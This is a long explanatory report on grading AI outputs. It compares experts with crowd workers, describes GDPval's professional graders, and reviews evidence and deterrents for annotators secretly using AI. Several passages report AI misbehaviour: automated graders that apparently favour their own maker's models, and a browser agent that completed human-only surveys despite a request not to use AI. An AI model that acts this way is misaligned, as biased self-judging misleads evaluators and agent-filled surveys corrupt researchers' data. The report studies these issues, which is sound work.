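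On datasets with graded scores, all 11 models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also detect, while experts apply stricter criteria. They describe this explanation as speculative.

The datasets also differed in difficulty. For example, non-experts judged whether a reply fitted a telephone conversation, while experts scored machine translations. Models may agree less with experts because researchers hire experts for harder tasks. In one JUDGE-BENCH dataset, experts and crowd workers had rated the same conversations for safety, and GPT-4o's agreement with the two groups was similar, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowd workers.

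*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) similarly found that most models answered legal questions more like lay people than like legal professionals who answered the same questions. But the study measured the models' own opinions, not their ability to judge responses.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the opposite pattern when both groups had scored the same texts. The texts came from SummEval, a 2021 dataset in which 16 systems each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary. An LLM judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but none of the six Narayanan tested agreed meaningfully with the crowd workers.

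Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not scoring at random. But their scores depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it. The summarising system explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, the amount expected by chance. The crowd's scores were therefore reliable, but they could not be used to rank the 16 systems.

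Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts scored the summaries twice and could see one another's first scores before the second round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as background. The dataset may also contain an error, because such consistent scores would normally show some relation to the experts' scores. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures within each group, but those figures would also match if the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries.

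*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found that a crowd disagreed strongly with experts about summaries. On factual consistency, agreement with the experts (alpha) was −0.35 for the crowd and 0.65 for the language model Gemma 3. The study used the same four criteria as SummEval and may have used the same scores, so it may not be independent evidence.

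### Four meanings of "qualified"

Studies use "qualified" to mean at least four different things. Credentials, such as a medical licence or an MFA, show that a person has completed training in a field, but not that they can apply a particular set of annotation rules or will take the time to do so.

Fluency matters when annotators judge wording or tone, but fluent speakers may still miss errors about a culture they do not know. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges can find cultural errors, therefore required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the country concerned, as well as to be proficient in both English and the target language. Its 44 annotators were native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

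Annotators can also qualify by belonging to the group that a product serves, as the patient panel did in the study of cancer messages. They can report whether an answer is clear or reassuring to someone in their position, but belonging to the group does not qualify them to check a drug dosage.

Annotators can qualify by passing a test on the task itself. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) developed a two-step test for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 200 workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

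In the first step, workers were taught how to judge six qualities of a summary, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article. They then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. One document included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 workers failed this attention check. Of the 200 workers, 26 (13%) passed the first step.

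The second step tested endurance. Workers spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries on how well each captured the main points of its article. Nineteen workers started and 12 finished. Everyone who finished passed, whatever scores they gave, so 6% of the original 200 workers qualified, at a cost of about $43 each. One of the 12 had submitted most of the tasks faster than a person would normally need to read the articles.

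Zhang and colleagues then gave the qualified workers a new task, comparing summaries with a reference summary. Eight of the 12 completed it, and their alpha was 0.53. Among 276 workers who had not taken the test, alpha was 0.08.

The test selected workers who agreed with one another, but their judgments may not have been correct. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or zero.

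GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts' scores on the same sample. A worker could now probably pass such a test by copying a chatbot's answers, so an online test also needs a way to prevent AI use.

### Whose preference counts

The argument for experts is strongest when most users would miss a mistake that could cause harm. A company that claims its medical chatbot is accurate needs physicians to check the answers, but to support a claim that patients prefer the chatbot, it needs to ask patients.

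In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), physicians gave physician-written answers an average of 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave the same answers 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for emotional tone. The physicians' scores did not vary, so they may have treated these answers as a reference standard. Even so, only the patients' scores showed that the answers were hard to understand, and an accurate answer is of little use to a patient who cannot understand it.

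In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated AI replies to questions about weight-loss surgery as more complete than physicians' replies (4.5 versus 3.4). But patients may not know what a complete medical answer should include, so their scores are better evidence that they felt well informed than that the replies left out nothing important.

Another argument for expert evaluation is that people often prefer answers that mislead them. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), even though crowd workers missed more errors in assertive responses. Training a model on such preferences could make it sound more certain without making it more accurate.

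Replacing crowd workers with experts does not solve this problem if the experts also report only a preference. The law professors chose the answers they would rather give to students. Their choices reflect a professional opinion about what helps students, but do not show which answers students would choose or learn more from.

Open voting sites such as Arena measure users' preferences on a large scale. In 2026, Arena does not require voters to have credentials or pass a test. Its votes can support claims about what its visitors prefer, especially since visitors write their own prompts and know what they wanted from the answer, but not claims about accuracy on subjects the visitors do not understand.

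*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much accuracy affects users' choices between two responses. The estimates below are for an average user who does not reject both responses, when the two have the same style and come from the same model. This user picks a response that scores 10 out of 10 for accuracy over one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, and a 7 over a 3 about 73% of the time. Some of the accuracy scores may be wrong, which could make users seem less sensitive to accuracy than they are.

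Users also have different preferences, most of all about links, emoji and tables. About 46% dislike emoji, so a model that uses them could win a majority of votes and still be the wrong choice for nearly half its users.

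## GDPval: professionals grading work in their own occupation

OpenAI's GDPval tests how often AI models produce work as good as an experienced professional's, which required annotators who do such work themselves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, editing and industrial engineering. OpenAI released 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and hired professionals to grade the models' work on them.

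Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing. The 220 tasks take a professional almost seven hours each on average. Graders compare each model's deliverable with a human expert's, and the main result is the share of comparisons in which they find the model's work better or equally good.

### Who wrote the tasks and who graded them

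According to the October 2025 version of the GDPval paper, experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to contribute tasks.

However, the paper gives these requirements in a passage about recruiting people to create tasks. It gives much less detail about the graders. They worked in the relevant occupation, and OpenAI found "additional occupational experts" to do the grading. The paper does not say whether the graders also averaged 14 years of experience.

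The version that Patwardhan and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a new appendix that fills some of these gaps.

| Requirement | Task writers | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in the occupation | At least 4 years, 14 on average | At least 4 years, average not stated |
| Record of recognition, promotion and management | Required | Not stated |
| Interview | Video interview | AI-assisted interview |
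| Background check | Required | Not stated |
| Questionnaire about the occupation | Not stated | Required |
| Training | Live calls, a trial task and a quiz | Paid training, content not stated |
| Fluent English | Required | Required |

The two interviews may be the same interview. Graders may also have had to pass the background check and quiz, because the paper says experts had to pass them "to participate in the project".

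The questionnaire could be the most useful requirement for graders, because a job title can cover very different work, as "physician" did in Bologna and colleagues' study. But the GDPval appendix does not describe the questions or how OpenAI scored the answers.

According to the appendix, none of the paper's authors graded, and pay did not depend on how the models performed. Contributors earned at least $40 an hour. OpenAI sometimes paid bonuses to speed up the work, subject to quality checks. These bonuses may have given some graders a reason to hurry.

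### One comparison, from request to vote

A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows one of the tasks for concierges. A private golf club in Hawaii lets new members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The task is to make a PDF that shows the club's concierges how to enter reservations for these stays. It comes with two reference files, one with the steps and one with screenshots. The PDF must be easy to follow, look professional and work both in print and on a screen.

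The grader reads the request and the reference files, then opens two unlabelled PDFs, one by a human expert and one by GPT-5. A careful grader would check that each PDF includes every step in the right order and puts each screenshot beside the step it illustrates. Someone outside the occupation could make these checks, but a concierge is more likely to notice an instruction that would confuse a new colleague. The grader then chooses the better PDF or calls a tie, and explains the decision in writing.

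Graders took over an hour per comparison on average. A grader's first comparison on a task took an average of 109 minutes, so later comparisons on the same task were probably faster because the grader already knew the files.

To study why models lost, OpenAI's researchers read some of the graders' written explanations and then used a language model to sort them all into categories. Graders mentioned factual errors in 2 to 3% of the deliverables from each of the four models studied, and complained more often about missing content or files. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors are relatively rare, but the explanations include only the errors that graders noticed and chose to mention. Professionals who spend an hour on a comparison should miss fewer errors than the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study, but GDPval did not measure how many they missed.

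The sorting also affected the conclusions. In the October 2025 version, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. The ICLR version instead lists Claude and GPT-5 as the two models that followed instructions better.

Appearance influenced the votes. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to check its work, mainly for layout faults. The new prompt removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. This does not show that graders were superficial, since a professional is right to mark down a damaged document.

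Claude's results also varied by file type. It won 48% of comparisons on slide decks but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Good design may have helped Claude, but the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, so the gap cannot be attributed to appearance alone.

### How much 1,980 judgments can show

OpenAI tested seven models. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt:

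220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 judgments per model

At one hour per grading, evaluating a single model would take 1,980 hours, about a year of full-time work. At the minimum rate of $40 an hour, this would cost $79,200. Few research groups could afford that, and OpenAI says it also offers an automated grader because of the cost.

Repeating the attempts makes the result depend less on any one deliverable, and using three graders makes it depend less on one person's taste. But the nine judgments of a task are not independent, because some tasks suit a model better than others. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the paper, with 47.6% wins or ties. If all 1,980 judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points either way. If the nine judgments of each task gave no more information than one, it would be about 6.6 points. The true margin is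 between these values.

Results for single occupations are much less certain. Each is based on five tasks and 45 judgments per model, and the paper does not report how many people made the judgments.

The 47.6% counts a tie as a success for the model. The 2026 poster calls 50% on this measure the "parity line", but a model can reach it while losing more often than it wins. For example, a model with 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses scores 50%, but it would score 45% if each tie counted as half a win.

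The experts who wrote the tasks also produced the human deliverables, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* explains. They knew exactly what they meant by each request, which probably gave them an advantage over the models. They also had unusually strong careers, so their work is harder to match than a typical professional's.

### Clues to who made each deliverable

OpenAI removed model names from the filenames, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers left the style and content unedited so that graders would judge what each model had produced.

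This is a reasonable choice, since style is part of the quality of a report or presentation. But a grader's opinion of a company could then affect the vote. Suppose graders recognise a model in 20% of comparisons, and dislike of its maker turns a win into a loss in a tenth of those. The model's score then falls by 2 percentage points, or about 40 of its 1,980 judgments. Adding more graders would not correct this if they held the same opinion.

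A two-point difference can change the order of closely matched models, though it would not have changed the overall findings in 2025. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 82.0% on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%, a gap of 1.7 points.

Graders' opinions about AI in general could matter more. Every comparison in the main results is between a model and a human, so a grader only has to recognise which deliverable came from AI for those opinions to affect the grade. OpenAI told participants the purpose of the project. Some may have favoured the human because they feared for their jobs, while others may have favoured the model because AI impressed them. If most graders leaned the same way, all the models' scores would shift together, and the comparison with human professionals would be wrong even though the ranking of the models could still be right.

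OpenAI paid the graders and made four of the seven models, but the winner was Claude, made by its competitor Anthropic. This is some evidence against a strong bias towards OpenAI, though a smaller bias remains possible. OpenAI could have estimated it by asking graders to guess the source after each vote and checking whether those who guessed correctly voted differently, but the paper reports no such test.

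### No stated rule on graders' use of AI

Neither version of the GDPval paper says whether graders could use AI. OpenAI monitored how long they took, and reviewers flagged work that showed little effort. These checks could catch a grader who voted after five minutes, but not one who had a chatbot compare the files and explain the verdict, then waited before submitting.

If some graders relied on ChatGPT, their errors might not cancel out. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with human graders when it judged work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models often favour their own responses. Graders who relied on ChatGPT could have brought the same preference into the human votes. There is no evidence that any of them did, but without a stated rule on AI use, readers cannot tell what OpenAI asked of graders.

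The paper also does not state a rule on AI use for the experts who made the human deliverables, although it describes them as "unaided" when it estimates how much time AI could save. Whether experts use AI can affect how well a model compares with them. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the same 220 tasks, the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat AI-assisted human work only about half as often as unassisted work.

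### Later results and the move to automated judges

Models have improved quickly on GDPval. The 2026 poster reports that the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons with industry experts. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026, but the results table in OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether professionals did the grading or how many took part.

Zeinali and colleagues used the same tasks but replaced the professional graders with an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Human experts checked 32 of its verdicts on GLM 5.2 and agreed with 23 (71.9%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the judge could agree with experts nearly as often as they agree with one another, or only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

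In both versions of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human expert graders and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute. Later GDPval scores are therefore comparable with the 2025 results only if both the tasks and the graders are similar.

### What the graders' experience added

Professional experience was useful for checking the tasks. Graders rated 89% of the 220 requests as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. People outside an occupation have little basis for this judgment. The high rating supports the claim that GDPval measures realistic work, regardless of which deliverable graders prefer.

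Experienced graders still often disagreed on the winner. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time, with half credit given when only one of them called a tie, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. OpenAI asked other professionals to review a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as usable but weaker than the human's.

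No laypeople graded the same deliverables, so GDPval cannot show how much the four-year requirement changed the results. It also does not compare graders with different amounts of experience, so it is unclear whether people with five years in an occupation grade any better than those with one, or whether those with ten grade much better.

The automated grader offers the closest thing to a comparison with graders from outside the 44 occupations. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, about 5 points less than they agreed with one another. This is limited evidence that careful outsiders would reach many of the same verdicts, because the grader's performance partly reflects the knowledge of the experts who wrote its scoring guides. OpenAI also excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not score reliably.

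A direct test would give lay people the same files and amount of time, with no scoring guide. They might do well on the golf club's reservation instructions, where the reference files contain most of what a grader needs. A nurse's or engineer's task would be harder, because a grader might need to know the correct answer already to notice a serious mistake.

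## Annotators who used AI, and attempts to stop them

Patwardhan and colleagues did not say whether GDPval's graders could use AI. This matters because estimates of AI use in other paid online work range from under 1% of responses to over 80% of participants. Almost all of these estimates are for written answers, such as summaries and survey comments, rather than votes between two responses.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in 2023

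In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract from about 400 words to about 100. Around the start of June 2023, 44 workers wrote 46 different summaries. The instructions did not mention AI, so using it broke no stated rule.

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, detected only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on human summaries of the same abstracts, collected before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It classified 97 to 99% of summaries correctly in tests.

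The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The published range of 33 to 46% comes from using these two scores as cut-offs and does not account for sampling error. Together, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures span 20% to 61%.

To check the classifier, the researchers recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Many workers pasted passages from the abstract, so pasting does not prove AI use. But of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier labelled 10 as AI-written.

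*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in 2025, repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. The same three researchers worked on it with colleagues from Microsoft and from Prolific, which has an interest in the result. They gave 161 workers no instruction about AI and estimated its use in three ways:

- **Counting** the summaries with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%.
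- **Averaging** the probabilities gave 35.2%. Three summaries with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30% count as two AI summaries under the first method and as 1.8 under this one.
- **Correcting** the count for the classifier's known errors gave 35.4%.

The usual formula for such a correction is:

share using AI = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of human summaries and misses 10% of AI summaries. If it flags 35% of all summaries, the corrected share of AI summaries is (0.35 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10), or about 35%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. False alarms matter more when few people use AI, so if the classifier flags 12%, the corrected share is only about 8%.

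### Asking, blocking or both

Three weeks later the researchers tested ways to reduce AI use. They divided 720 Prolific workers at random among nine groups. Some workers received no request about AI, some an indirect one to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and some a direct one not to use language models. The researchers combined each of these with no hurdle, with an abstract shown as an image, or with a page that disabled copying and pasting. The preprint by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gives the estimated share of AI use in each group:

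| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | Copying disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged over the table, the direct request lowered AI use by about 6 percentage points, the image by about 8 and disabled copying by about 7. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could be due to chance. Combining the direct request with either the image or disabled copying lowered the estimate from 27.6% to about 16%, a relative fall of just over 40%.

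Each group had only about 80 workers, so differences between individual groups are uncertain. Some of the remaining 16% may also be false alarms. In the first Prolific study, the classifier labelled 9% of summaries as AI-written even though the workers had not copied and pasted any text.

Afterwards the researchers asked workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Of those given neither a request nor a hurdle, 15.8% said yes, compared with 3.0% of those given only a direct request. The classifier's estimates for the same two groups differed much less, at 27.6% and 24.0%. The request seems to have reduced workers' willingness to admit AI use more than it reduced the use itself. Low self-reported use in a study that bans AI is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

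Other evidence supports this reading. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, since they had either finished implausibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface. Only 11 of them admitted it.

The image made chatbots harder to use for the task in 2023 because the ones most people used could not read images. Chatbots gained that ability soon afterwards, as the published version of the study acknowledges, so using an image would probably deter fewer people today.

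### Estimates from 2025

More recent figures for Prolific are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the final text to see whether that person could have typed it.

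Despite measures to deter AI use, about 9% of participants submitted text that they could not have typed. This text came from elsewhere, but not necessarily from a chatbot. Some of these participants may have had another person answer for them, since they were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

Participants who used AI also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. An organiser who keeps only the best performers could therefore end up with a larger share of AI users. In simulations, undetected cheating at this level reduced observed effects by 10% and increased the required sample size by up to 30%.

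For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in July and August 2025. It asked for opinions about privacy and drones in multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The researchers suspected AI use if a participant admitted it or if copy-and-paste patterns suggested that a chatbot had written the answers.

They suspected 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 92% for Mechanical Turk.

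The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect a few operators more than typical workers. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some may have been working together, or one person may have held several accounts. Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who used AI on either platform.

The measured rate of AI use on Prolific fell from about a third in 2023 to 8 or 9% in 2025, but the tasks and detection methods differed, so the fall does not show that workers there stopped using chatbots. The 2023 task was dull, laborious and easy to give to a chatbot, whereas the 2025 survey asked for short opinions.

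Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count people who have ever used it or people who used it in a particular study. Stanford Graduate School of Business described a survey in which about two-thirds of respondents said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and about a quarter said they sometimes did. A third of people can use AI occasionally even if fewer than a tenth use it in any one study.

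Rates also vary among companies that supply survey participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a preprint that examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text a person had probably not written. At a thirteenth company, around 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific funded the research and built the detection tool, so the low figures need independent confirmation.

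### What researchers have seen

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 and received 155 usable responses, mostly from people in language technology. Of the respondents, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed AI-written ones.

This figure is the share of researchers who ever noticed a case, so a researcher with one suspicious answer among 5,000 counts the same as one with 2,000. The figure may be too low, because some researchers never looked, or too high, because people worried about the problem were more likely to take part. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed AI-written answers, but they had run studies for longer and so had more chances to find some.

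Thirty-one of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually a warning (21 researchers) or attention checks (19), and 10 of them had disabled copying. All 31 still found AI-written answers at some point. The survey cannot show whether the precautions reduced the number, because the published figures don't include a comparison between these researchers and the 56 who had noticed nothing.

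The problem directly affects the evaluation of language models, because 58 of the 100 researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, more than for any other purpose.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). It also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two related services that companies used for data labelling and human review. Amazon's only explanation, in a closure notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), was that the decision followed "an assessment".

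The platform's highest rates of suspected AI use therefore no longer describe any service researchers can hire from. But its workers may look for similar jobs, and a worker and organiser told reporters that many had already moved to competing platforms before the closure. If they move to Prolific and keep using AI as much as the 83.7% rate suggests, estimates for Prolific from the summer of 2025 could be too low for a study that starts now.

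### Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

Crowd workers earn little and rarely deal with the same researcher twice, whereas contractors who train AI models have ongoing jobs, written contracts and supervisors who read their work. Cox (2026) reported in September that some of these contractors used AI anyway, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media.

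Contractors on OpenAI's projects rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, among other tasks, and a single group of projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three of the contractors. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, may not use AI. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using it.

The written rule for reviewers forbids using AI to review work or to write feedback and comments, and it counts the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation as AI. It also forbids AI detectors, including GPTZero, because "they are not reliable". Reviewers must judge for themselves whether someone used AI, based on the overall pattern of repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work instead of a single clue.

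One contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. "I just needed a little boost," the contractor said, adding that the job had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. Another contractor said AI use was "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly, and that there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands.

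Two of the contractors had worked through Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how many people had been dismissed, so the report shows that AI use happens in this workforce but not how common it is. The contractors spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press.

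Banning AI does not ensure honest votes either. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, described paying no attention and choosing responses at random, or deliberately choosing the worst one. These votes were worthless, but no check for AI would have caught them, because a person made them.

### Requests and declarations

The simplest ban is a request not to use AI. It takes almost no effort and makes the organisers' expectations clear, but annotators can ignore it. Participants in a Prolific experiment for *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) had explicit instructions not to use outside language models, but the researchers still found pasted text that a chatbot had very probably written.

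A declaration goes further by asking annotators to promise not to use AI. Xu and Malkin told one group of 50 Prolific participants that the study needed the opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to work without AI. They suspected nobody in this group of using AI, compared with four people in the group that received no request. The result is encouraging but inconclusive, because a gap this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the promise had no effect. Any effect could also have come from the request that accompanied the promise.

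AI agents can now operate a web browser and fill in a survey without help, and requests may work better on them than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin instructed each of three agents to complete each of three versions of their survey 30 times. The table shows how many attempts each agent completed.

| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
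| Request not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Copying disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request stopped Claude in every attempt, but disabling copying never did. Perplexity completed seven attempts despite the request, and each time chose the answer saying it could not guarantee that it would work without AI. The agents also usually admitted to being AI when the survey asked at the end. Both a request and a final question are therefore useful to organisers, even if people often lie in response. The researchers tested only three agents, and newer ones may behave differently.

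A ban also has to define AI use. The rule for OpenAI's reviewers covers grammar and translation tools, while Wang and colleagues' ban on language models left annotators free to check facts with a search engine. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about half of the 120 researchers who answered the question named situations where some AI help would be acceptable, most often to polish language, and about 12% said it never was. Annotators may also disagree about what counts as acceptable use unless the protocol specifies it.

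### Technical hurdles and careless work

Disabling copying makes AI less convenient to use, but it doesn't make annotators more careful. Xu and Malkin disabled it for 51 participants on Mechanical Turk. They suspected at least 27.5% of them of using AI, compared with 83.7% of the unrestricted group, although the usual signs of pasting were missing and the two figures are not strictly comparable. But 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" or "no" in answer to open questions and "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

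Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had the same problem in a task much closer to evaluating model responses. Mechanical Turk workers read two texts, decided whether the second was factually consistent with the first, rated their confidence and wrote a short explanation. The researchers disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut to discourage AI use. They read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363, or 49.2%.

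Submissions failed mainly because their explanations were meaningless, contradicted the label or obviously repeated other text. None of this proves that a worker used AI, so the 49.2% figure measures bad work rather than AI use. Even among the submissions that passed, agreement between workers was close to chance. The workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part, a much lower bar than Zhang and colleagues' qualification test.

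The 165 crowd workers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* worked under similar restrictions. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, added several checks for bots and poor work, and limited the task to 20 texts to reduce fatigue. The workers agreed with human coders less than language models did.

Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers keep copying enabled and record it. Blocking pasting removes the most useful evidence of AI use, so it may reduce the number of cases but make the remaining ones harder to detect. Xu and Malkin suspect that blocking would work better on a platform with more conscientious participants, but such participants may need only a request not to use AI.

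### Screen capture and supervised work

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with hired biologists on biology tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. It combined several kinds of ban on the biologists' use of AI.

The researchers instructed the biologists not to use AI unless a task explicitly allowed it, but permitted all other internet resources. With each answer, the biologists had to declare whether they had used AI, which sources they had consulted and how long they had taken. Those hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork also had to turn on a feature that captured their screens as they worked. The researchers also compared the submissions by hand with answers from AI models.

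Unlike declarations, screenshots don't depend on annotators' honesty, but each shows only one moment on one screen. Comparing solutions with AI answers offers a second chance to notice copying. However, only people hired through Upwork had to provide screen captures, and the paper doesn't report the number of violations, so it is impossible to tell how much the screenshots added to the instruction alone.

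The measures also suited the work, because each biologist had up to five hours per task and was paid $200, which left room for some extra administration, and the answers included computer code that the researchers could compare in detail. But the biologists were doing tasks, not judging responses. If an annotator only votes for Response 1, organisers have almost nothing to compare, because a careful annotator and a chatbot may both choose it.

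Xu and Malkin describe screen recording as a last resort for researchers, because it invades privacy and determined participants can still get around it. They suggest that platforms could instead offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for online exams.

In-person supervision gives organisers the most control. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend laboratory sessions or supervised online sessions when a study depends on authentically human answers and other measures seem insufficient. One researcher in their survey preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers in the spring of 2025 and did not see some habits that were common online, such as visiting other websites during the survey. But they told some students to use a language model and others not to, so the pilot did not test whether supervision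 enforces a ban.

None of these studies measured forbidden AI use among supervised annotators, and the case for supervision rests mainly on common sense. Supervision is also practical only for some evaluations. The medians in Mei and colleagues' audit were three annotators and 170 items. If each annotator judges every item at two minutes per judgment, the work takes 17 hours in total, which a supervisor could watch in a few days. Supervision would be impractical for GDPval, where specialists spend about an hour on each judgment.

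### What a ban costs

Asking people not to use AI can make their own work worse. In the Prolific study, the researchers counted how many of the original abstract's keywords for essential information each summary kept. The direct request lowered keyword retention by 5.8%. In earlier work, this measure had closely matched human ratings of quality.

The fall in AI use explains little of the drop in these keywords. AI-written summaries did keep more of them than human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), but the request reduced AI use by only about 6 percentage points. In the preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues also found a 6.2% drop among the summaries that the classifier labelled human. They suspect that the request made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, which is a good way to summarise. Annotators who have to explain their votes might likewise hesitate to quote the responses they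 are judging.

Enforcement also produces false accusations, which make up a larger share of all accusations when fewer annotators use AI. Suppose a check catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators. If 90 of 1,000 annotators use AI, the check flags 72 of them and about 46 honest annotators, so 39% of those flagged are innocent. If 800 use AI, it flags 640 of them and 10 honest annotators, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are innocent.

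In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the survey answers and judged whether AI had written them. They suspected six participants who showed no other sign of using AI, and accepted the answers of 11 whose copying or own admission suggested they had used it. Most of the apparent false accusations were on Prolific, and most of the apparent misses were on Mechanical Turk.

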